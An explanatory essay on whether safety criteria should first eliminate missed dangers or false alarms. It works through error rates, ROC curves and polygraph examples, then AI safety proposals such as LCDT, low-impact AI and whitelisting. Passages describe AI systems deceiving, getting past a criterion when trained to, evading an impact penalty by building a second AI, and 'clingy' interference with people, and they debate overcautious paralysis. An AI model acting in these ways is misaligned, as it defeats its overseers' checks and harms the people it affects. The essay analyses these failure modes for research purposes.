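# Fixing Missed Dangers Before False Alarms in Research on Safety Criteria

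## What does it mean to remove missed dangers before false alarms?

A safety criterion is a rule or test that labels each case, whether a single action or a whole system, as either safe or flagged. Radiologists apply such criteria when they read mammograms, airport staff when they X-ray luggage, and AI companies when they filter what a model may answer. A criterion can fail by labeling a dangerous case safe (a missed danger) or by flagging a harmless case (a false alarm).

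Designers can seldom eliminate missed dangers and false alarms at the same time, so they have to choose which to work on first. If they start with missed dangers, they first look for a criterion that misses none, or as few as they can manage. They accept its false alarms at first and then try to reduce them.

In AI safety research, Shimi and Hubinger take the first of these steps in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. They would like to forbid an AI system only from deceiving people, but they have no definition of deception exact enough for that. They therefore propose to "overapproximate" deception by ruling out a broader property that includes it along with much that is harmless. That property is planning ahead, and their version rules it out by having the system treat the decisions of all other agents as beyond its influence. Such a system has no reason to deceive anyone, but Shimi and Hubinger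 concede that it also has no reason to ask a human to open a door. The second step would be to allow harmless requests again while still preventing deception.

### Error rates, base rate and precision

Four quantities describe how a criterion performs. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Many fields instead report specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. The base rate is the share of all cases in the population that are dangerous, and it doesn't depend on the criterion. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous.

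Precision follows from the other three by Bayes' rule. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate. Dangerous cases that the criterion flags make up *s* × *b* of all cases, and harmless cases that it flags make up *f* × (1 − *b*). Dividing the dangerous flagged cases by all the flagged cases gives

precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1 percent. A strict criterion flags all 10 dangerous actions and 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones. A lenient criterion flags 7 dangerous actions and 10 harmless ones. The table also includes a criterion that flags every action and an improved version of the strict criterion that still flags all 10 dangerous actions but only 10 harmless ones.

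| Criterion | Dangerous actions flagged (of 10) | Harmless actions flagged (of 9,990) | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 999 | 100% | 10% | about 1% |
| Lenient | 7 | 10 | 70% | 0.1% | about 41% |
| Flag everything | 10 | 9,990 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Strict, improved | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |

The strict criterion clears 8,991 actions, none of them dangerous, even though its precision is only 1 percent. A reviewer who reads all 1,009 of its alarms will find all ten dangers, but about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. The lenient criterion reduces the reading to 17 alarms, but three of the dangers are not among them.

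Low precision is mostly due to a low base rate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American review of the evidence on lie detectors, describes a hypothetical test that flags 80 percent of liars and about 16 percent of truthful people. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, the test flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 are guilty, so its precision is 83 percent. Among 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, the same test flags 1,606 people, of whom 8 are spies, so its precision is only half of one percent. Anyone looking for rare dangers should expect similarly low precision, even from a test that does well when the danger is common.

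### Moving along the curve and raising it

Many criteria give each case a score and flag every case above a threshold that the designer picks. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of eye pressure readings, which doctors use to check for glaucoma. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so no threshold separates the two groups completely.

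The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a criterion's sensitivity (vertical axis) against its false alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. It runs from the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that the criterion flags nothing, to the upper right, where it flags everything. Changing the threshold moves the criterion to another point on the same curve, so reducing false alarms increases missed dangers, and vice versa.

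Mammography figures that Swets and colleagues use as an example illustrate this. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 percent catches 80 percent of cancers and raises false alarms for 20 percent of women without cancer. One who acts at 2 percent catches 95 percent and raises false alarms for 50 percent. Swets and colleagues leave the reader to judge from a graph whether the two points lie on one curve, which would mean that the radiologists are equally good at detecting cancer and the second just has a lower threshold. The points very nearly do lie on one curve under the common simplifying assumption that the scores of women with and without cancer form bell curves of equal width. The centres of the bell curves are then 1.68 standard deviations apart for the first radiologist and 1.64 for the second.

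The strict and lenient criteria from the table could likewise be a single test with two settings. On the same assumption, a score that catches 70 percent of dangers at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent will catch 99 percent of them at a rate of 10 percent, which usually means all ten when there are only ten dangerous actions. In the misses-first order, a designer who starts from the strict criterion and simply raises the threshold will remove 989 false alarms but miss three dangers again, so the first stage will have gained nothing.

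The second stage therefore needs refinement, a change that better separates harmless cases from dangerous ones and so raises the whole curve. The National Research Council notes that greater accuracy reduces both errors, while a new threshold at the same accuracy always trades one for the other. Refinement usually requires evidence that the old criterion ignored. For example, the strict criterion might flag every file deletion. A refined version might also check whether the system itself had created the file a minute earlier as scratch space, and allow the deletion if so. This reduces false alarms without letting any danger through if all such deletions are harmless, but if some are not, the designer has lowered sensitivity without noticing.

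A test can be so inaccurate that no threshold is acceptable. The National Research Council compared two thresholds for one test, using a hypothetical 10,000 employees of whom 10 were spies. The first missed 2 spies and accused 1,598 loyal employees, while the second missed 8 spies and accused 39 loyal employees. The council judged that real polygraph tests would do worse than either, and concluded that they were too inaccurate to justify relying on them to screen employees.

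Researchers often sum up a curve by the area beneath it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. When dangers are rare, this number can make a test look better than it is. *PSA: Consider alternatives to AUROC when reporting classifier metrics for alignment*, a post about tools that detect misbehaving AI models, recommends reporting sensitivity at fixed false alarm rates of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent, or about 10, 100 and 500 false alarms in the 10,000-action example. If the scores for harmless and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width, even a test with an area of 0.99 catches only 58 percent of dangers at the 0.1 percent rate. To catch 99 percent, it would have to flag about one harmless action in six.

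Changing what counts as a danger can also reduce the number of false alarms without improving the test. Officials at the US Department of Energy told the National Research Council that their polygraph programme looked for serious breaches of security. Of the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 gave suspicious readings, and the examiners cleared all of them after they admitted to minor infractions. By the programme's stated aim, these were 85 false alarms (assuming that none of the 85 was hiding something worse), but the examiners seemed to count them as successes. If minor infractions are the target, however, then every employee who had committed one and passed the test is a missed danger, and the council had often heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one. The two error rates are meaningful only if the definition of danger stays fixed, so a strategy that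 repairs one error after the other has to keep the same definition through both stages.

### The criterion that flags everything

Removing every missed danger is easy if nothing else matters. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013), a post from Frama-C, a set of tools for checking C programs, considers an analyser meant to warn of every out-of-bounds memory access. Such an analyser could print a warning wherever the program follows a pointer or indexes an array. It would be sound, meaning that it provably flags every dangerous case, but also, in the post's words, "pretty useless". A commenter on Worley's *Robustness to Fundamental Uncertainty in AGI Alignment* makes the corresponding point about AI, that the most obvious way to avoid building a dangerous system is to build no system at all.

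High sensitivity alone is therefore not evidence of progress. A criterion that flags 99 percent of actions at random will catch, on average, 99 percent of the dangerous ones. On the graph, a criterion that flags at random falls on the diagonal, whatever share of actions it flags. Along that line, sensitivity equals the false alarm rate and precision equals the base rate. The criterion that flags everything is at the diagonal's upper end.

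The first stage must therefore meet a minimum standard of usefulness to count as an advance. The weakest requirement is that the criterion lie above the diagonal, so that the actions it flags are at least somewhat more likely to be dangerous than actions picked at random. The strict criterion in the example easily meets this requirement, since the actions it flags are ten times as likely to be dangerous. A more demanding requirement is that the criterion allow enough of the actions that make the system useful. The strict criterion allows 90 percent of harmless actions, which may be enough, but not if all the system's useful work falls in the other 10 percent. For example, an assistant barred only from talking to people could still take most actions, but it would not help most of its users. No single minimum suits every task, so a designer who follows the misses-first order ought to set one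 in advance for the task at hand.

### Error preference, threshold and research order

Discussions of safety criteria often do not separate the question of which error is worse from the questions of where to set the threshold and which error to research first. People can agree on any one of these and disagree on the others.

In the example, the lenient criterion does less harm even if a missed danger is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. Its three missed dangers and 10 false alarms weigh 310, while the strict criterion's 999 false alarms weigh 999. The best threshold depends on the base rate as well as on how bad each kind of error is. The National Research Council notes that when only one case in a thousand is a true target, almost all the errors will be false alarms, and that this is a reason to flag fewer people.

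Choosing a threshold means picking a point on today's curve, while a research order concerns how to get a better curve. Two teams could weigh the two errors identically and both want the improved criterion from the table, which catches all 10 dangers with only 10 false alarms. One team starts from the strict criterion and looks for ways to clear the 989 surplus alarms. The other starts from the lenient criterion and looks for the three dangers it misses. Only the first team follows the misses-first order, although both have the same values and goal. The order also doesn't determine which criterion is used in the meantime. The first team could keep its strict criterion in the laboratory for years while the lenient one stays in service.

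How bad each error is affects which approach to choose, but it cannot settle the choice alone, because the first team's approach is only worthwhile if the team can remove the extra false alarms.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems care about what people care about. Worley's *Comparing AI Alignment Approaches to Minimize False Positive Risk* ranks broad approaches to alignment by how likely each is to seem workable and then fail disastrously, on the reasoning that a disaster would be worse than a missed opportunity. A reader could mistake this preference for one kind of error over another for advice on which kind to fix first. It is a reason to choose one approach over another, but it leaves open whether researchers who have settled on an approach should fix its missed dangers or its false alarms first.

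The terms in these posts are also easy to misread. In most fields "positive" means flagged, so a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a missed danger. Worley uses "positive" to mean "judged to work", so a false positive is an approach that people trust but that fails badly (a missed danger), and a false negative is a sound approach that they wrongly reject (a false alarm). Worley's advice that researchers prefer false negatives therefore means accepting false alarms, though a doctor would read it as the opposite.

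Other terms also differ between fields. Geer and Roytman (2018) note in *Remember the Recall* that epidemiologists use "sensitivity" for what library scientists call "recall", and "predictive value positive" for precision. Swets and colleagues call a threshold "lenient" when it takes little evidence to raise an alarm, so their lenient test flags more cases, whereas the lenient criterion in the 10,000-action example flags fewer.

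## Why would missed dangers come first?

The simplest reason to begin with missed dangers is that they usually do more harm than false alarms. The other reasons concern what happens once a criterion is in use, such as whether anyone notices its mistakes and can undo the harm.

### Unequal costs

Let *m* be the cost of a missed danger and *a* the cost of a false alarm. With sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the average loss per case is

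expected loss = *b* × (1 − *s*) × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *f* × *a*.

The first term covers missed dangers and the second covers false alarms. In the 10,000-action example, the strict criterion misses no dangers and raises 999 false alarms, for a total loss of 999*a*. The lenient criterion misses three dangers and raises 10 false alarms, for a loss of 3*m* + 10*a*. The strict criterion is better if 3*m* is more than 989*a*, that is, if a missed danger is more than about 330 times as bad as a false alarm.

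This break-even ratio depends heavily on the base rate. With the same error rates, it would fall to about 33 if one action in 100 were dangerous instead of one in 1,000, and rise to about 33,000 if one in 100,000 were. So two people who agree on how bad a disaster would be can still disagree about the right criterion because one of them thinks disasters are rarer.

The same reasoning applies to a single case. If the probability of danger is *p*, flagging is the better choice when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 percent in effect treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who acts above 2 percent treats it as 49 times as bad. A designer who thinks a missed danger is 330 times as bad should flag any action with more than about a 0.3 percent chance of being dangerous.

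All of this supports using a strict threshold when missing a danger is harmful enough, but researchers can work on a different criterion from the one in use. If finding the three dangers that the lenient criterion misses were easier than clearing the strict criterion's 989 surplus alarms, they would do better to work on the lenient one in the laboratory and keep the strict one in use until they finished.

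When progress comes in steps, the relative harm of missed dangers and false alarms does affect which is fixed first. The table gives each criterion's loss, counted in false alarms, before and after partial progress.

| Criterion | Missed dangers | False alarms | Loss if a miss costs 100 false alarms | Loss if a miss costs 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 999 | 999 | 999 |
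| Strict, with 500 false alarms cleared | 0 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| Lenient | 3 | 10 | 310 | 3,010 |
| Lenient, with two missed dangers found | 1 | 10 | 110 | 1,010 |
| Strict, improved | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, clearing 500 false alarms halves the strict criterion's loss at once. Finding two of the three missed dangers still leaves the lenient criterion slightly worse than the original strict one, so nobody benefits until researchers find the third. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, clearing 500 of them leaves the strict criterion worse than the original lenient one. When the two errors are not equally harmful, it is therefore better to improve whichever criterion is already better. This gives the misses-first order only if missed dangers are harmful enough, given their base rate.

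### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long debated whether the consequences of a mistake should affect how much evidence a scientist demands. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had tried to keep values out of science by separating the discovery of hypotheses from their justification, where only reason and evidence would count. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers noticed that values could not be kept out of justification either.

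Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone who labels an AI system "safe" makes the same kind of decision.

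Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. A doctor and a vet might both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, and no single standard of evidence would suit both. On Jeffrey's view, researchers working on safety criteria would publish the scores and the ROC curve and let each user choose a threshold. They would then have no reason to prefer one error to the other, and would try to raise the curve.

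Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that Rudner's critics were right about his argument, but argues that scientists who advise policymakers still cannot avoid value judgments, for practical reasons. For example, an adviser who has to describe a risk as "low", "medium" or "high" must round a borderline estimate up or down, and the better direction depends on which mistake would do more harm.

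Douglas had earlier found that value judgments enter before anyone calculates a probability. Her article *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. Safety researchers face similar borderline cases when they label examples for testing a detector, and their choices affect the curve they publish. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore hard to carry out completely, though publishing the curve still gives users more choice than publishing a verdict.

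Like the expected-loss formula, Rudner's argument is about how much evidence a "safe" label needs. A designer can fully accept Rudner's argument and still start research from a lenient criterion, as long as nobody relies on that criterion yet.

### Complaints and silence

A stronger reason to fix missed dangers first is that false alarms are often easier to notice. An employee whose harmless file deletion is blocked will ask why, and someone will look into it. If the criterion passes a dangerous deletion, nobody has a reason to look until something goes wrong, and even then they may not trace the harm to the deletion. Everyday use therefore gives designers much more evidence for fixing false alarms than for fixing missed dangers.

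In the 10,000-action example, reviewers who read the strict criterion's 1,009 alarms will see all of its mistakes. The lenient criterion's three missed dangers are among the 9,983 actions it cleared, and auditors sampling those actions at random would have to read about 6,300 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed danger. Starting with the strict criterion therefore lets a designer learn from mistakes that turn up in normal use, instead of having to search for them.

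This argument is relevant to the order of research, but it depends on missed dangers going unnoticed. If an inspector passes a faulty aircraft and it crashes, investigators will spend months finding out why. Missed dangers are harder to notice when the harm is slow, when it has many possible causes, or when someone is hiding it, as a spy who passes a polygraph test has reason to do.

False alarms can also be harder to notice than missed dangers. If a regulator rejects a drug that would have worked, the patients it would have saved never find out, whereas people harmed by an approved drug may well complain. Similarly, when funders reject a research programme, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments on AI safety, Collman suggests that a proper review of past decisions would count the bets people made by doing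 nothing as well as those they made by acting. Without such a review, decision-makers get blamed only for the dangers they missed.

Complaints are also poor evidence about which alarms are false. People may complain when a criterion correctly blocks something dangerous. If an operator responds by raising the threshold, complaints will fall, but more dangers will be missed without anyone noticing. Designers need a way to check each complaint, and they need to measure missed dangers separately, for example by planting cases known to be dangerous. Such cases can be difficult to obtain. Someone testing a detector for deception by AI systems needs examples that are definitely deception, but a false statement from an AI system may be a mistake.

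### Relying on a "safe" verdict

People often use safety criteria to decide what they can leave unchecked. If so, the important number is the share of cleared cases that are dangerous:

danger among cleared cases = *b* × (1 − *s*) / (*b* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)).

Of the 9,983 actions that the lenient criterion clears, 3 are dangerous, or about 0.03 percent. The share was 0.1 percent before anyone applied a criterion, so a "safe" verdict only cuts the chance of danger to about a third. An operator who leaves an AI system to work unattended relies on every "safe" verdict being right, so the remaining risk adds up. Among 1,000 cleared actions, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one is dangerous, and among 10,000 the chance is about 95 percent.

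Some operators have to check even the cases marked "safe" until missed dangers are rare. Until then, reducing false alarms doesn't help them much, because they still have to check the cases it moves from "flagged" to "safe".

It is less clear when a designer can say that missed dangers are rare. The strict criterion caught all ten dangerous actions, but a criterion that catches only 74 percent of dangers would have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. To be 95 percent confident that a criterion catches at least 99 percent of dangers, a tester would need it to catch every one of about 300 known dangerous cases, which must be representative of those that will come up in use. Proving the criterion sound avoids the need for such a sample, but only for cases that satisfy the proof's assumptions.

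An average miss rate is also a poor predictor of how often a criterion will miss dangers when someone is looking for gaps in it. An attacker who finds one dangerous action that the criterion passes can repeat it as often as necessary. An AI system might find the same gap if its training rewards it for getting past the criterion.

Collman describes a related asymmetry between solutions and dangers. People are very unlikely to have a workable solution to a deep and complex problem if none of them has a clear model of one, but a danger can kill people even if nobody has a clear model of it. Failing to think of what might go wrong is therefore not enough to support a "safe" verdict.

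The argument applies only to criteria that people use to give permission. Police who arrest everyone a test flags rely on the "flagged" verdict, so they need a test with very few false alarms, even if many guilty people pass it. It would make sense for them to fix false alarms first.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A reviewer can release a harmless action that a criterion held by mistake, but may not be able to repair the harm from a dangerous action that the criterion let through. Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and holding it for a day causes a loss of one unit but reveals for certain whether it is. If the harm would be permanent and amount to 1,000 units, waiting is better, because going ahead immediately has an expected loss of 10 units. If staff could repair the harm for 20 units, the expected loss falls to 0.2 units, which is less than the loss from waiting.

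Waiting helps because of what the reviewer learns. If the extra day reveals nothing, the reviewer faces the same choice a day later. Flagging cases makes the most sense when someone has the time and means to investigate them.

Irreversible harm can also end the research itself. A team that wrongly shuts down a harmless system can study the mistake and try again, but a team that releases a catastrophic one may not be able to. For the same reason, a plan that proceeds in small steps, with chances to stop and check, is safer than one that has to be right the first time.

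But this argument, too, is mainly about criteria already in use. Researchers can test a lenient criterion on recordings of past actions, where its missed dangers hurt nobody, and repair it before anyone uses it. The argument supports fixing missed dangers first most clearly when researchers can improve a criterion only by using it on real cases. False alarms can also do irreversible harm. A patient may die waiting for a treatment that a regulator wrongly held back, and a company that cancels a harmless project may be unable to reassemble the team.

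### Rejecting approaches that might have worked

*Robustness to Fundamental Uncertainty in AGI Alignment*, first published in 2018, applies the arguments about how much harm a mistake does and whether it can be undone to the choice of research programmes for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Its author, Worley, expects AGI to lead either to enormous benefits or to existential catastrophe, with few outcomes in between. Rejecting a programme that would have worked delays the benefits, while pursuing one that unexpectedly fails causes an "astronomically large" loss. Worley concludes that, all else equal, researchers should prefer a false alarm about a workable programme to a missed danger.

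Researchers could also try to make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Worley considers this hard to control because it depends largely on how error-prone individual researchers are, and therefore recommends trading one kind of mistake for the other. On the ROC curve, this means choosing a stricter threshold. The advice includes no method for the second stage of the misses-first order, which is to work out which of the rejected programmes were sound.

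Worley's first example concerns what an AGI's designers should assume about moral facts. Alice prefers cake to pie and wants to be the only one who eats cake. Bob prefers pie and wants to be the only one who eats it, so both can have what they want. An AGI that took the Golden Rule to be a moral fact might reason that Alice, who doesn't want others to eat cake, must not want to eat it herself. If there are no moral facts, the AGI's assumption leaves both people worse off. Worley recommends that designers leave open whether moral facts exist, even though aligning an AGI may then take longer.

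The "all else equal" condition matters in a second example, about whether an AGI would have a mind. Worley recommends assuming that it will, even though methods that work either way seem safer than methods that require a mind. Worley suspects that the methods that work either way, which adjust the system's algorithms or have it learn from human behaviour, would all fail. They would optimise for the appearance of alignment, or for a good fit to the data, and drift away from what people value. Rejecting the methods that require a mind could therefore leave no workable method, which would offer no protection if people built AGI anyway.

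Critics have similarly objected that Worley's comparison assumes rejecting a programme only delays success, when someone else may build an unsafe AGI in the meantime. Suppose a programme would have a 50 percent chance of ending well if it produced the first AGI. It is worth pursuing if the likely alternative has a 20 percent chance of ending well, but not if the alternative has an 80 percent chance. If every outcome is either a complete success or a catastrophe, and delay does little harm, this comparison depends only on the probabilities, not on the size of the catastrophe.

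Another reply is that people have to trade off the two errors even when human extinction is at risk. In the 10,000-action example, flagging everything is better than using the lenient criterion if a missed danger is more than about 3,300 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed danger were infinitely bad, flagging everything would be better than any criterion with even a tiny chance of missing one. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion about AI, so people who work on catastrophic risks still have to decide how many harmless systems they are willing to stop. If a designer treats a missed danger as extremely but not infinitely bad, the resulting standard will often look overcautious to most people, even if the designer has weighed both errors correctly.

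### The dangers of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under a strong precautionary principle, governments must act against any possible serious harm, even without proof that it will occur. Sunstein argues that this rules out every option, including the precautions themselves, because they also carry risks. A country that closes its nuclear power stations for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air. In his view, the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people pay attention to some dangers and overlook others. He still supports a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments also consider what the precautions cost.

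Sunstein's objection affects the expected-loss calculation, which gave every false alarm the same small loss. Some of the harmless actions that a criterion blocks, such as an urgent security update, might have prevented a disaster. Suppose one of the strict criterion's 999 false alarms blocks such an action, the lenient criterion allows it, and the resulting harm is as bad as a missed danger. The break-even ratio then rises from about 330 to 494. If three of the false alarms block such actions, the strict criterion is worse than the lenient one however bad a missed danger is. Designers who want to fix misses first should therefore find out what their criterion blocks as well as how often it blocks something.

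A criterion strict enough to prevent every danger may rule out everything worth doing. Collman has objected to the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs" because many people will take it to mean that researchers already know how to make AI safe if they are willing to sacrifice performance. David Krueger, who had introduced the phrase in a set of slides, replied that the slides gave a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety.

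Collman raised the same worry about proposals to make AI systems act conservatively enough to be safe under many possible definitions of safety, arguing that this would probably lead to paralysis. A researcher who posts as davidad and defends this approach agreed that the most likely failure is a system that does nothing. But davidad thought designers could avoid paralysis for some valuable tasks, such as building robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures. These robots would talk to people only through a highly structured script. Davidad acknowledged that such tasks might not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI. A strict criterion could therefore allow useful work but still leave people exposed to AI from less careful developers.

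## Which proposed criteria for safe AI began by being too strict?

Shimi and Hubinger made LCDT too strict on purpose because they could not define deception exactly. Other AI safety researchers have treated other dangers similarly, though no founding statement seems to present fixing misses first as a general strategy. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) explicitly start with a criterion that would stop an AI from doing almost anything, then look for ways to let useful effects back in. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) come close to this approach. They prove a limit on how far a guardrail can underestimate harm, and list overcaution first among the problems they leave open. Whitelisting, tests of goal-directedness and rules that permit only actions known to be safe fit the pattern only in hindsight.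 Most of these proposals exist only on paper or in small experiments, unlike the filters that AI companies have deployed.

A criterion may be too strict because its designers can't yet tell some harmless behaviour from dangerous behaviour. Researchers may later find a way to tell them apart. But if a useful behaviour is itself dangerous, refining the criterion won't make that behaviour safe to allow.

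### Low-impact AI

A powerful AI with the goal of making paperclips might take over the Earth's resources to make more of them. Its designers could add conditions, such as not killing anyone, but they would need more and more of these as the AI became more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein instead penalise the AI for changing the world much at all. It chooses the plan with the highest value of

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

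where *u* is how well the plan achieves the AI's goal, *R* is the plan's impact on the world and *μ* is the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on *u* so that a huge success can't make up for a huge impact.

To measure impact, they compare a world in which the AI is switched on (*X*) with one in which a chance fault keeps it off (¬*X*). They would describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V<sub>w</sub>* stands for the values of these variables in a world *w*, one version of the penalty is

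*R* = max<sub>*w*</sub> |P(*V<sub>w</sub>* | *X*) − P(*V<sub>w</sub>* | ¬*X*)|.

This is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without changing some of the variables.

The penalty on impact treats good and bad changes alike. Armstrong and Levinstein would rather penalise only the bad ones, but they don't know how to define those in advance. A low-impact AI could kill a few cancer cells, but it could not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. It might not be able to do anything noticeable, because the news that it had acted could affect economic policy or later AI research.

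The simplest way to loosen the criterion is to start with a very large *μ*, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. This is much like moving a threshold. Armstrong and Levinstein think this method is unsafe, because the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

Suppose a useful plan has *u* = 0.6 and an impact of 0.3, while a dangerous plan has *u* = 1 and an impact of 0.9. The AI does nothing when *μ* is above 2, and chooses the useful plan when *μ* is between about 0.67 and 2. If the dangerous plan had an impact of only 0.4, the AI would choose it whenever *μ* was below 2.5, and would never choose the useful plan. A safe setting of *μ* exists only if the useful plan achieves more per unit of measured impact than the dangerous one, and designers may not know whether it does.

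Armstrong and Levinstein therefore prefer to make exceptions for particular effects, since designers can describe what they want from an AI much better than everything they want to avoid. One exception covers the message *O* that the AI sends to its users. The penalty then compares worlds in which the users receive the same message, whether it came from the AI or from a random generator:

*R* = max<sub>*w*</sub> |P(*V<sub>w</sub>* | *X*, *O*) − P(*V<sub>w</sub>* | ¬*X*, *O*)|.

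The AI still can't affect the world by any other route, but the criterion no longer offers any protection against a dangerous message.

A narrower exception covers a successful result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device would pick one if the AI were off. The penalty compares worlds in which the owners announce that the chosen stock beat all the others. The random device has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the best stock, so a world in which the AI succeeds has to resemble one in which the owners got lucky. The AI can make a good outcome much more likely, but only if that outcome could have happened without it.

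One proposal uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice calculates one coordinate and Bob the other, and each evaluates its plans only for the case where the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so each AI's output counts as low-impact, but together they hit the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI could learn a general concept of low impact from low-impact cases and apply it elsewhere. But the AI might learn that nothing should happen if a second AI is off and that a nuclear war should start if it is on. That concept fits the low-impact cases perfectly, and they found no easy way to rule out concepts like it. They also warned that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

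Low-impact AI is strict mainly because it doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Making that distinction fully would require telling the AI what people value, which is the difficulty the approach was meant to avoid. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, conclude that some information about what people value is necessary even to measure impact. In their example, an AI's actions put the Earth slightly out of balance, which significantly shifts the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

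### Whitelisting and clinginess

Alex Turner's whitelisting starts by discouraging all changes and then lists the ones an AI may make. The AI estimates what each object is, for example a 95 percent chance that something is a vase. When an action shifts probability from "vase" to "broken vase", the AI gets a penalty proportional to the shift, unless that change is on the list. The AI can learn the list from examples of acceptable changes. Each entry has a direction, so designers can allow the AI to mend vases without allowing it to break them.

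A whitelist blocks any harmless change that nobody thought to include. Turner argued that an incomplete list would make the AI miss opportunities but would not make it unsafe. In a test on 100 random grid worlds of at most 5 by 5 squares, agents received a reward for reaching a goal quickly but no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. With moderate noise in its sensors, an agent with a whitelist broke none and still reached every goal. With more noise, it failed in up to 10 of the worlds. A short list can cover everything an agent needs to do in such a simple world, so the test is weak evidence of how much a whitelist would block elsewhere.

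A whitelist can also miss dangers, because it covers only changes that the AI's categories can express. If the AI passes a powerful magnet over a hard drive, it may destroy the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the AI gets no penalty.

A more serious objection is that the penalty can also apply to unlisted changes that other people make, so the AI can improve its score by stopping them or by locking objects away. Turner calls this "clinginess". Under most criteria, a false alarm only blocks an action, but here it gives the AI a reason to interfere with people, so a stricter list can make the AI more dangerous.

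One suggested fix is to penalise only changes that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Turner doubted that this was enough, because people also react to what an AI does. For example, an AI that cured sick people would incur penalties for anything they broke after recovering, and could avoid these by putting its patients in stasis. Turner later proposed a possible solution to this problem, called clinginess, but acknowledged that the solution had drawbacks.

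Naiff and Goel find a fault in each of the obvious baselines for measuring an AI's impact. If the AI compares the present with the world at the start, it has a reason to reverse everyone else's changes. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may undo its own past effects even when people have come to depend on them. Comparing its plans with what would happen if it stopped acting now avoids both problems, but a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash, so this baseline would count crashing as low impact.

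Naiff and Goel also review measures that penalise changes more selectively. One of these, relative reachability, penalises an AI only for losing the ability to bring about other states of the world, so it tolerates many changes that the AI could reverse. Another, attainable utility, considers how well the AI could achieve a range of other goals. If *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is how well it could do on goal *i* after action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

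Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(∅)| / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(∅)|.

The penalty discourages the AI from gaining power as well as from losing it. But Naiff and Goel report that an AI could get around the penalty by building a second AI, whose abilities would not count as the first one's. Making a measure more selective can therefore reintroduce a danger.

People can add missing entries to a whitelist one at a time, and Turner suggested that the AI could ask permission for a change that stood in the way of many good plans. Fixing clinginess is harder because it requires distinguishing effects the AI is responsible for from those other people choose. Turner thought this distinction could probably be made simple enough for an AI to use. Turner has since rejected the original proposal's premise that a reward function specifies an AI's goals, so it is also uncertain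 whether training with such a penalty would produce an AI that tries to avoid side effects.

### Goal-directedness as a necessary condition

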